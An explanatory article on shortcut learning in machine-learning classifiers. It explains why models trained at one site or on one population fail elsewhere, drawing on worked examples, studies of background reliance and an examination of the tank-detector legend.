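# Shortcut learning from location and context: why models trained in one place or population fail in others

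## Shortcuts, places and populations: the terms

Machine-learning models often do much worse in a new place, or on new people, than their test scores suggested. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to use a phone's magnetic readings to identify which stretch of tunnel its carrier was walking through in an old silver mine in Germany. Median precision (the share of a model's answers that were right, averaged over the stretches) was 0.992 when the test readings came from the same recordings as the training readings. It was 0.797 with a phone that had supplied no training data, and 0.532 with a new person carrying a new phone.

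A common cause of such drops is a shortcut, which is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change, because it relies on a cue that happened to accompany the answer. Places contain many such cues. A fixed camera always films the same trees, and a hospital's scanner leaves its own marks on every image. A model that recognises the trees or the marks can often guess the answer without using anything about the animal or the patient. But other things can cause the same drop, so the drop alone is not enough to identify the cause.

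### Training, testing and the random split

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a week of phone records, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. Developers collect examples with known answers instead of writing the rule by hand, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match those answers. The procedure takes no account of how the program arrives at a match.

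To estimate how the classifier will do on new cases, developers keep some examples out of training and test it on those. They usually choose them by a random split, which shuffles all the examples and sets aside a portion, such as a fifth. If the data come from 100 cameras with 1,000 pictures each, the training set will hold about 800 pictures from every camera and the test set about 200. A rule like "this hillside usually means deer" then improves accuracy on the test set as well as the training set. A held-out-site test divides the data by site instead. The classifier might train on pictures from 80 cameras and be tested on pictures from the other 20, where the rule about the hillside doesn't help.

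In the mine, part of the high score came from near-copies of test data in the training set. The models read windows of up to 700 measurements, about 14 seconds of walking. If each window starts one measurement after the last, neighbours share 99.86% of their contents, and a random split puts a near-copy of most test windows into the training set. When Platte and colleagues spaced the windows 100 measurements apart instead of 2, the random-split precision fell by a median of 0.256, though some of that fall reflects the smaller training set. *ReLaG* (2026) tested for the same effect on synthetic data about peptides (short protein chains) that belong to families. Predictions correlated with the true values at 0.86 under a random split but at only 0.74 on separate data standing in for real use. Splits that kept related peptides on the same side gave test scores close to 0.74. For maps, *CITYREP*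 (2026), a benchmark of predictions about cities, describes a random split as a measure of interpolation, in which the model fills gaps between points it already has.

A random split can overstate every model's performance, and in the mine it also failed to show which models would do better on a new phone or person. Among the 96 model settings that used more than the magnetic field's strength alone, rank on the random split had almost no correlation with rank on a new phone (−0.05) or a new person (−0.11). The rankings on the new phone and the new person had a correlation of 0.82 with each other.

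A model may score worse at a held-out site because the site is harder, not because it is unfamiliar. *Forward-Facing Near-Infrared Adds Little to Colour for Farm-Machinery Traversability* (2026), a study of recognising ground that farm vehicles can cross, points to a control for this. The control compares two models on the same frames from the site, one trained without any data from the site and the other trained on different frames from it. A hard site lowers both scores, so the gap between them measures how much training on the site helped.

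Such tests remain rare in some fields. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease*, a systematic review, found that about 95% of studies validated their models only on data from the original dataset, and about 4% used an independent group of patients.

### What counts as a shortcut

The current use of the term "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). In its simplest example, a network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: use the shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or the position. The trained network used position, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no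 better than chance once stars and moons could appear anywhere.

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by the tests they pass. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on new examples of the same kind. A shortcut also works on new examples of the same kind but fails on systematically different ones. The intended rule, here shape, works on all three. Shape is the intended rule because people expect it to be; nothing in the training pictures marks it as such.

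More formal definitions do not quite agree. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. In training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, so P(answer | core, spurious) differs from P(answer | core). When the model is used, the two probabilities are equal. Read strictly, this definition excludes the stars and moons example, because shape already determines the answer and position adds no information. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition, and contrasts the test-based definition with a causal one, in which a shortcut is any feature whose link to the answer is not causal. The test-based definition has the practical advantage that an experiment can check it.

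A model that learns a shortcut may not fail because of it until the model is used in a new place or population. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) analyzes this in a toy learner with one signal that is reliable everywhere and one cue whose correlation with the answer, ρ, varies from group to group. In the noisy version of the model, the learner comes to rely on the cue once its average correlation across the training groups exceeds a threshold γ. This reduces accuracy in a new group only if ρ there is below γ. The learner does worse than guessing only if ρ is negative, meaning the cue points to the wrong answer.

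### Words for places and populations

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Site | One place of data collection | A camera, a hospital, a campus, a field plot |
| Location feature | An input that reveals where an example comes from, openly or indirectly | Latitude and longitude (openly); the same tree stump in every picture from one camera (indirectly) |
| Context feature | Anything surrounding the object or person to be classified | The grass under a cow |
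| Homogeneous population | A training group whose members share circumstances that vary elsewhere | Students at one university, who all have the same term dates |
| Distribution shift | A difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use | Training on summer photographs, use in winter |
| AUC | The chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect | At 0.8, the sick person gets the higher score in 8 of 10 pairs of one sick and one healthy person |
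| Absolute coordinates | Positions measured from a fixed origin | A phone at 51.5° north, 0.1° west |
| Relative coordinates | Positions measured from a reference point that belongs to the case at hand | The same phone, 3 km from its owner's home |
| Reference point | The origin of relative coordinates, which someone has to know or estimate | The home, which software may have to guess from where the phone spends the night |

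*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) separates two kinds of distribution shift: a change in the mix of inputs and a change in how inputs relate to answers. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) calls these covariate shift and outcome shift. Training on a homogeneous population leads to problems of the first kind. Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict from census data whether a person has a job, using only people aged 25 or under. Most people that young are still in school, which makes them easy to predict. On the general population the model was right 66% of the time, while a model fitted to people of all ages reached 73%. In a second version, the training set included older people but over-represented the young. Giving the older people more weight raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without any new data.

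### Three failures that look alike

A model that does well where it was trained and badly at a new site may have used a shortcut. It may instead have learned a relationship that really holds in the first population but not in the second. Or there may have been nothing to learn, and the good score at the first site was luck.

When a dataset has many measurements and few people, some combination of the measurements will always fit by chance. In *Replicability of multivariate brain-behaviour associations depends on clinical profile*, Wang, McPherson and colleagues (2026) took 162 brain measurements and 43 measures of mental performance from a large British health study and searched for the weighted combinations that correlated best. With 50 people, the average correlation was 1.00. In people from the same study whom the search had not used, the average was −0.03.

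A small test set can mislead even when the model is sound. In *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to distinguish depressed people from healthy ones using brain scans. It was 61% accurate on a large test set. When they tested it on many random groups of 20 people, its accuracy ranged from 35% to 95%, and it reached 70% or more in 30% of the groups. A dummy classifier that ignored the scans showed the same general pattern, so the spread had nothing to do with brains or depression. A test on 20 patients at a single new site is just as small, so it can make a model look much better or worse than it is.

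Testing on many new people from the original site shows whether a pattern was only noise, because noise will not hold up in new data. A shortcut will pass this test, and so will a relation that holds only in that population, so passing does not rule out either.

In the employment data, the relation between inputs and outcome changes between populations. Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia without using education as an input. It was right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. Education affects employment and Marylanders have more of it, so people with the same inputs had different chances of having a job in the two states. When the researchers added education to the inputs and retrained on West Virginia, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. This remedy added an input, whereas one would normally try removing an input to counter a shortcut.

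The best way to tell these two apart is to change only the suspected cue. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) does this for robots that act on camera images and instructions in words. In training, each task tends to come with its own irrelevant visual cue. The test pairs one task's instruction with another task's cue and counts how often the robot attempts the task that the cue accompanied in training. A high count shows directly that the cue is driving the behaviour, which a low score at a new site cannot show.

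Researchers sometimes can't swap the cue because they don't know what it is. *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning* describes a test that doesn't require knowing the cue, using models that distinguish two types of lung cancer. Adding one hospital's images of the first type to the training data sharply reduced errors on that type at that hospital, but raised errors on the hospital's images of the second type. Extra examples of the first type should not make a model that relies on tissue worse at identifying the second in that hospital alone, but they would have this effect on a model that recognises the hospital and returns the only label its training images carried.

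With records of people's lives, neither method may be available, which leaves retraining without the suspect input. If that input was a shortcut, the score at home should fall and the score at the new site should hold up or improve. If the relation itself differs between the sites, removing the input helps little at the new site, while a model fitted to the new population does well using the same inputs with different weights. This evidence is weaker because other inputs may reveal the location just as well as the removed one, and a model fitted at the new site may have found a shortcut that works there.

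### When context is information

Whether a cue is spurious depends on the task. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) show this in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* with photographs of land birds and water birds. The water behind a bird is a spurious cue if the task is to classify the bird by its body, but it is the relevant cue if the task is to classify the bird by habitat. The paper also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world (water birds do spend more time on water) from those that data collection creates, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the water birds. The first kind has at least some chance of holding in another place.

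Location helps models identify species. *Mapping Species From Crowdsourced Data Using Machine Learning* (2023), an account from Climate Change AI, reports that accuracy across 40,000 species rose from 75% to 82% when the image classifier was combined with a model of where each species lives. In *RANGE* (2025), an image classifier alone was right 66.1% of the time on 8,142 species, and adding any of the location models tested improved on that. Removing context can also lower accuracy. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, found that classifying only the cropped object helped on unusual backgrounds but reduced accuracy on familiar ones.

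A stricter policy would keep only those inputs that cause the outcome, on the theory that causes work the same way everywhere. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tried this on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education and politics. In all 16, models with every available input beat models with only the causal ones, at home and in the new domain. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that many of the non-causal inputs in these datasets barely changed their relation to the answer from one domain to the next, so naturally they helped. They generated data from the equation

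y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

where x is the cause, r is a set of other inputs, and s is 1 throughout training. With s still at 1 in the test, the model that used everything won. With s at −1, so that the other inputs pointed the wrong way, the model that used only the cause won. The two results are compatible, and the disagreement comes down to how often real inputs flip. Nastl and Hardt's datasets suggest that in ordinary tables of personal data they seldom flip badly enough to matter. That is no guarantee for images or sensor readings, where an input may identify a single camera or phone.

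Platte and colleagues gave some of their mine models the phone's tilt along with the magnetic readings, which helped in some tests and hurt in others. In a second mine, where the models had the full direction and strength of the field, tilt raised precision by a median of 0.010 on the random split but lowered it by 0.202 on a new phone. In the silver mine, models that had only the field's overall strength were useless with a new person, and adding tilt raised their precision by a median of 0.538.

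## Why a model trained in one place relies on the place

A model may learn a shortcut because it is the best rule for the training data. In other cases, the shortcut and the intended rule fit the training data equally well, so the data don't determine which one the model learns. Both cases can be worked through by hand.

### A background more reliable than the animal

Suppose a classifier has to tell deer from boar in pictures from fixed cameras, and the training pictures are split equally between the two animals. At the training sites, deer mostly appear on open hillside and boar in woodland, so the background indicates the right animal in 95% of pictures. Many pictures are dark or show only part of an animal, so the visible shape indicates the right animal in only 85%. Suppose also that the two cues are independent given the label, so among pictures of deer, the shape is misleading as often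 on a hillside as in woodland.

A cue that is right with probability p multiplies the odds of the animal it points to by p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each cue gets a weight equal to its log-odds:

background: ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94

shape: ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73

Let b be +1 if the background points to deer and −1 if it points to boar, and let s be the same for the shape. The best predictor for the training data computes

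log-odds of deer = 2.94b + 1.73s

and answers "deer" when the result is positive. Since 2.94 is larger than 1.73, the result always has the same sign as b. The shape never changes the answer. It only changes the predictor's confidence, which is 99% when the cues agree and 77% when they disagree.

At a new site where both animals use both habitats, the background is right half the time, by chance:

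| Background | Shape | Share of pictures at home | Share at the new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 80.75% | 42.5% |
| Right | Wrong | 14.25% | 7.5% |
| Wrong | Right | 4.25% | 42.5% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.75% | 7.5% |

The predictor is right in the first two rows, so it scores 95% at home and 50% at the new site. A rule that used only the shape would score 85% at both sites. When the cues disagree at the new site, the predictor is still 77% confident but is right only 15% of the time.

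Training worked correctly here, since no rule based on these two cues can beat 95% at home. More pictures from the same sites would therefore lead to the same predictor, but pictures from other sites could change it. If a fraction q of the training pictures came from sites where the background is uninformative, the background's overall reliability would be 0.95 − 0.45q. Once q exceeds about 22%, this drops below the shape's 85%, and the best predictor follows the shape instead. This assumes that the site can't be identified from the picture. If it can, the best predictor can keep using the background at the sites where it works.

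### Two rules that fit equally well

Now suppose a model has to predict whether students are at home, using the positions of their phones along a straight road. Every student lives at km 10 and is at home 60% of the time. The model receives the phone's position x and the position of the student's home h. Two rules are available:

absolute: at home if x = 10

relative: at home if |x − h| = 0

Because h is 10 for everyone, both rules give the same correct answer on every training example. In a second town, all the homes are at km 40 and nobody goes near km 10. The absolute rule always gives the answer "away" there, which is right only 40% of the time, while the relative rule is still always right.

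One remedy is to give the model only the distance |x − h|, so that it can't learn the absolute rule. Training on people with varied homes also works, without changing the input. Suppose the people in the training data live all along the road and spend their time out at places where others live. Position alone then doesn't help predict whether someone is at home. The best rule that uses only x always answers "home" and is right 60% of the time, while the relative rule is right every time.

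This works only if the homes vary widely. If they were only at km 10 and km 40, a model could learn "at home if x is 10 or 40". That rule would be perfect as long as neither group visited the other's town, but it would fail in a third town. The model also needs h, or something from which to work it out. Without that, varying the homes stops the absolute rule from working but gives the model no better rule to learn.

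### When relative coordinates help

Distance from home solves the problem on the road because the answer does not depend on absolute location, since being at home means the same thing at km 10 and km 40. It also works because the location of the reference point, the home, is known and correct.

Flood risk does not meet the first condition. Two people may both be 2 km from home, one on a flood plain and the other on a hill. A model that receives only distance from home has to predict the same risk for both. Their absolute positions would distinguish them, and so would their heights above the nearest river. Height above the river is also a relative coordinate, but its reference point affects flood risk.

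The second condition can fail for a night worker if software defines home as wherever the phone spends the night. For example, a nurse might live at km 10 and work nights at a hospital at km 25, spending 60% of her time at home, 25% at work and 15% elsewhere. The software places her home at km 25, so the relative rule labels her "away" when she is at home and "home" when she is at work. It is right only for the 15% of the time she spends elsewhere, whereas the absolute rule would be right all the time.

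### Data that leave the choice open

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish the same two situations. In a structural failure, as with the deer and boar, the intended rule scores worse than the shortcut on data like the training data. With underspecification, as with the phones, many rules score about equally well on such data but behave differently elsewhere, and arbitrary details of training determine which one the model learns.

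An epidemic is a simple example. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Data from the first weeks determine only that difference, so many pairs of β and D fit the data equally well but can predict peaks orders of magnitude apart.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in large models by training each model several times, changing only its random starting values. Fifty copies of a standard image classifier had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated pictures, their accuracy averaged only 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs also differed more in AUC on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the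 standard test set. The new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test suggested that sample size did not explain the wider spread (p = 0.007).

A change of population can have the same effect as a change of camera. Researchers built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from the genes of a mostly British group. Each predictor used different variants from the same clusters of closely correlated genetic variants. All did about equally well on other British people, but their ranking among those people had a correlation of only 0.135 with their ranking among people the study classed as non-British.

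The choice of remedy depends on the type of failure. Under underspecification, a developer can in principle steer training towards the intended rule without losing accuracy at the training site. In a structural failure, the intended rule is less accurate there, by ten points in the deer example. Training methods that look for rules stable across sites, covered in the section on camera traps, give up that accuracy.

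When a model is trained several times, a structural failure should affect every copy in the same way, while underspecification lets the copies differ. Differences between copies are therefore some evidence of underspecification, but agreement doesn't rule it out. If training consistently produces the same one of several rules that fit the data equally well, all the copies will agree.

### Simple cues and prominent cues

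Neural networks do have such preferences, sometimes strong enough to make them rely on a less reliable feature over a more reliable one. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured this with artificial data, where each example was a list of 50 numbers. A single threshold on one of the numbers could separate the two classes with at most 95% accuracy. Each of the other numbers could predict the class perfectly, but only with six thresholds, because the classes alternated in seven bands along its range.

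The networks scored about 95% on test data. When the researchers shuffled the simple number among the examples, accuracy fell to 50%. Shuffling all the other numbers made no difference. The networks could learn the harder pattern, since they reached 100% with the same amount of training data when the simple number was removed. So even on data like their training data, these networks did worse than they could have, unlike the deer predictor, which was the best possible for the place where it was trained.

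The researchers found a similar reliance on one feature when they used pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, with zeros always beside cars and ones always beside trucks. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs. Averaging several independently trained networks did not remove the reliance on the digit.

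Simplicity is one of several things that make a cue easy to use. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). The researchers created data with two cues, made one numerically larger, and compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier. When the cues were equally predictive, the networks favoured the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they favoured it even if it was less predictive. This bias towards the more available cue was stronger in deeper networks and almost absent in linear models, which only add up weighted inputs.

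Hermann and colleagues showed mathematically that a simplified model of a wide network with one nonlinear layer is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product aμ. Here a is the cue's amplification (how large it is in the input) and μ is a measure of its predictivity. A cue that is right 95% of the time has μ = 1.64, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. The less reliable cue therefore has more influence when its amplification is more than about 1.6 times the other's.

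In photographs, a larger area works like amplification. The same researchers trained a network on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label, and it favoured the larger object even when that object was less predictive. Backgrounds usually cover more of the picture than the object does, which helps explain why they so often become shortcuts. In the photographs of land birds and water birds described in the previous section, networks used the background more than its reliability justified. Making the bird larger, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour all improved accuracy on pictures where bird and background disagreed. Cropping can therefore help even when some background remains. Colour can stand out in the same way. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* analysed a set of red and green handwritten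 digits in which colour alone accounted for 25% of the variation in the pixels.

Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, found that in real images too, a cue that is too easy to learn can reduce accuracy even when the test images resemble the training images. They studied tissue slides, fabrics, ground surfaces and other images in which fine texture carries most of the information. The networks relied mainly on gradual changes across the image, such as shading and camera effects. Removing these changes from the training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10% on images like the training images, and by up to 40% on images with artificial fog. The fog test favoured the method, because fog mostly alters the same gradual changes the researchers removed. On everyday photographs with unfamiliar backgrounds, a more realistic test, accuracy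 rose by 8% and 4% in the two main experiments.

Removing the background in the deer example lowers accuracy at home, because the background is the more reliable cue there. But in the experiments by Şirin and colleagues, accuracy at home rose when the shortcut was removed, because the networks had been neglecting better information. An input can therefore be a shortcut even if removing it doesn't lower accuracy at home.

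### Why an early shortcut is hard to displace

Learning one cue first can stop a network from learning another. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved this in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* for a small network trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in small steps after each batch of examples. The inputs are lists of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The true label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, so neither number predicts the label alone. The third number is a shortcut that matches the label in all but a fraction λ of examples.

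The network learns the third number first, and its weight on that number grows exponentially. Soon it classifies most examples correctly and with confidence. Those examples then change the weights very little, so the network learns little of the true pattern. As d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut works and 0% on examples where it doesn't. Without the shortcut, the same amount of data would be enough for the network to learn the true pattern.

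The proof requires exceptions to become rarer as d grows, with λ shrinking faster than 1/log d. Preliminary evidence suggested that when λ stayed constant, the network eventually learned the true pattern too, though it did not forget the shortcut. Even a modest fixed share of exceptions may therefore help the network learn the true pattern. However, Steinmann and colleagues note that large networks can memorise exceptions individually and never learn the relevant features.

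### More data can help and then hurt

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A rule's total cost in bits is

L + N × D

where L is the length of the rule's own description, N is the number of training examples and D is the number of extra bits per example needed to correct the rule's predictions. Simple rules have a small L, and accurate rules have a small D. If a rule based on shape takes 2,000 bits more to describe than a rule based on background, but saves 0.1 bits per picture, it becomes the cheaper of the two after 20,000 pictures.

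By the same reasoning, still more data could make a model rely on location again. Suppose that each site leaves complicated marks on its pictures, and that recognising the site improves predictions slightly. With few pictures, the total improvement is too small to justify a rule complicated enough to include all those marks. The improvement adds up as the number of pictures grows, and eventually the model switches from the intended rule to one that depends on the site.

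To test this, Marty and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with either a simple unreliable cue, colour, or a complex one, small watermarks drawn from a different collection for each simulated site. In the watermark experiments, the networks relied most on the digit's shape at intermediate amounts of data, then switched to the watermarks as the data increased. Across the experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Larger collections of watermarks delayed the switch because the network had more to memorise.

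Adding data from the same sites therefore has a quite different effect from adding data from new sites. In the road example, a model that lists home positions needs a new entry for every town, while the relative rule stays the same length. Extra readings from the old towns only make the list more worthwhile. However, the experiments used digits with cues that were easy to separate, and real site cues overlap, so a developer cannot use the theory to work out how many sites are enough.

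### Classifiers that model the whole input

Most classifiers are discriminative: they learn the probability of each label given the input and can ignore anything that doesn't help. A generative classifier learns how probable the whole input is under each label, p(input | label), then uses Bayes' rule to choose the label for which p(input | label) × p(label) is largest. It has to model the animal as well as the background, so learning only the background isn't enough.

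*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compared the two types on five datasets. The hard test used either data from a new source or the group on which a model did worst, such as water birds on land. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Hard test | Home score, standard | Home score, generative | Hard test, standard | Hard test, generative |
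|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds and water birds | Worst group | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 79.4 |
| Hair colour in portraits | Worst group | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 69.4 |
| Cancer in tissue slides | Unseen hospital | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| Land use in satellite images | Worst region, later years | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 35.8 |
| Toxic online comments | Worst group | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 61.4 |

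The generative classifiers did better on every hard test, though on hair colour a standard classifier with a simple correction for unequal class sizes nearly matched them, at 68.9%. On toxic comments, the generative classifier scored almost 11 points lower than the standard one on data like its training data. All the models started from random values, so the comparison does not show how much of the advantage would remain over classifiers already trained extensively on other images.

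Measurements during training on the comments supported the explanation. The discriminative model soon received almost no correction from examples where the shortcut worked, as in the proof by LaBonte and Muthukumar, while the generative model kept learning from them. Size did not explain the difference, since a discriminative model of the same design and size as the generative one reached only 35.7% on the worst group of comments. Training that model to predict the text as well as the label did not help (35.4%).

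Generative classifiers do not solve the deer problem, though. A perfect generative classifier would learn that the background matches the animal 95% of the time and the shape matches it 85% of the time. Bayes' rule would then give the same weights, 2.94 and 1.73, and the same 50% accuracy at the new site. The method can correct a tendency to overuse a cue during training, but it cannot help when the cue really is more reliable in the training data. An experiment by Li and colleagues on artificial data fits this. A simple generative classifier almost ignored the shortcut when the intended cue was very consistent. When the intended cue became noisier, it did worse than a discriminative classifier, both on data like the training data and on the hard test.

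The image versions also need a lot of computation, an amount Li and colleagues describe as currently impractical. To classify one picture, the model adds random noise to it many times and measures how well it can remove the noise under each possible label.

### Where in a network the shortcut sits

A neural network processes its input in layers, each working on the output of the one before. If a shortcut were confined to one layer, developers could repair only that layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested whether shortcuts are confined in this way by training some layers of a network on clean images and others on images with an added shortcut. They divided each of four kinds of network into six blocks of layers and measured how much each block contributed to the extra errors the shortcut caused on clean images.

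The shortcut came from more than one block of the network. Blocks before the last one mostly picked up the misleading cue, and the last layers mostly stopped using the features that would have worked without it. On bird photographs, one common network misclassified 2.1% of clean test images after clean training, but 18.2% after training on images where the background nearly always matched the bird.

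Networks already trained on other images kept much of the useful information in their earlier layers. Training only the final layer on clean images removed between 67% and 88% of the extra error, depending on the network and the dataset. But this repair needs images in which the cue and the label are not linked. When Li and colleagues balanced only the number of land birds and water birds, without using background information, accuracy on the worst group stayed at about 32%.

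Networks also picked up different misleading cues at different depths. They picked up a watermark in the corner of an image in earlier blocks than the link between gender and hair colour in portraits. Tsoy and Konstantinov therefore recommend choosing which layers to retrain for each dataset and type of network.

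## Everyday photographs: cows, wolves, tanks and household objects

Writers on shortcut learning often repeat three examples: a classifier that fails to recognize a cow on a beach, one that tells wolves from huskies by the snow, and a tank detector that learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks. None of these examples measures how often backgrounds mislead a classifier. The cow is an illustration, researchers deliberately trained the wolf classifier to be bad, and the tank detector probably never existed. Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers cut objects out of photographs and paste them somewhere else.

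### The cow on the beach

The cow pictures appear in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, van Horn and Perona, 2018), though the paper's experiment used images from wildlife cameras. The figure shows three photographs, each with the five labels that received the highest confidence scores from Clarifai, a commercial service. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the label "cow" scored 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". The labels for another seaside photograph included "mammal" but not "cow".

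The beach labels are all correct. The service lists whatever it finds in a picture instead of choosing one animal, so "cow" may have come sixth. The figure shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not how common it is. It also doesn't show that the beach caused the failure, because it doesn't include how often the service misses cows on pasture.

### The wolf in the snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) built the wolf classifier for *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, a method for explaining single predictions. LIME makes many small changes to an input, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple model that approximates the classifier only near that input. For a photograph, LIME shows the regions that contributed most to the prediction.

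The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether explanations would help people notice the problem. They hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. The classifier got eight right and misclassified the other two, a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. Before seeing explanations of the predictions, ten students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterward, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked at the same pictures again without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change.

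That experiment was about people's trust, and it can't show how readily classifiers learn to rely on snow. The same paper has a better example, an unplanned shortcut in a classifier trained to separate online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94.0% of held-out posts, but on only 57.3% of web pages about the same two subjects, because the posts contained headers and authors' names that indicated the subject. When the researchers removed many such words, accuracy fell to 88.6% on the posts and rose to 69.0% on the web pages, so a developer comparing the two classifiers on held-out posts would have chosen the one that did worse on the web pages.

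### The tank detector that learned the weather

Some retellings wrongly present the wolf classifier's reliance on snow as an accident, including a 2017 article quoted in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on gwern.net. The essay is mainly about an older story, in which an army trains a network to find tanks in photographs. The network does perfectly on pictures held back from training but fails on new ones. Someone then notices that all the tank pictures were taken in one kind of weather and all the others in another.

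The essay collects dozens of versions of the story and finds that they contradict one another on almost every detail. The story is set in the 1960s, in the 1980s or during the 1991 Gulf War. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood. In some versions the sun shines on the tanks, and in others on the empty forest. The cue may be clouds, shadows, the time of day or a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. No version leads back to a report of the experiment.

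The earliest printed version in the collection is in a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, which called the story a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus retold it in a book that year without calling it a legend. *Detecting Tanks*, a post on Jeff Kaufman's website, ruled out a widely reused set of images as the source because the story was already in print by 1992.

Two real events may have inspired the story. In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later wrote that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled hearing a talk in Los Angeles about a network that detected tanks, roughly half a century earlier. He said he had suggested at the talk that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

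The essay proposes that Fredkin was at a talk about Kanal's project, and that his suggestion turned into a finding as people repeated it. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that the talk was about Kanal's project. If it was, Fredkin's suggestion was probably wrong, because an early report on the project describes a processing step that removes overall brightness from the images.

The essay also argues that the story exaggerates a real problem. Developers now routinely vary the brightness and colour of training pictures at random, and they usually start from a network already trained on a large and varied collection. These practices should protect against a brightness cue, but they offer less protection against a background cue such as a beach, which is still in the picture after its brightness changes.

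### Changing only the background

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured how much classifiers depend on backgrounds. They grouped photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into nine broad classes such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish. Then they separated the objects from the backgrounds and recombined them.

Classifiers trained on backgrounds alone were right about 40–50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. A little of that accuracy came from the objects, because in some versions the researchers covered the object with a rectangle whose size gave a clue to what was underneath. A model trained only on cut-out objects reached about 23% on the pictures with rectangles.

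The researchers compared two sets of pasted pictures to find out whether ordinary classifiers use the background when the object is in plain view. In one set, each object had a background from another picture of its own class, while in the other, the background came from a randomly chosen class. Pasting leaves rough edges in both sets, so any difference in accuracy should come from the backgrounds' content. Models trained on the nine classes were 13–22 percentage points less accurate on the random backgrounds, and models trained on all of ImageNet were 6–14 points less accurate.

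When the researchers varied the training set from a quarter to four times its original size, using pictures of the same kind, accuracy rose with size but this gap stayed almost the same. Dividing the nine classes into 144 narrower ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points. No one has yet explained why the models trained on all of ImageNet depend less on backgrounds.

The paper's best-known number, 87.5%, comes from a search for the worst case. It is the share of objects for which the researchers could find at least one background that made the classifier answer with the background's class. Even the most misleading insect background made the classifier answer "insect" for only about half of the non-insect objects.

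For about 35% of photographs, the classifier was right about the original but wrong when the same object was pasted onto a random background. This figure is more relevant to ordinary use than the previous one, but it somewhat overstates the role of the background, because the originals were unedited and pasting itself causes some errors.

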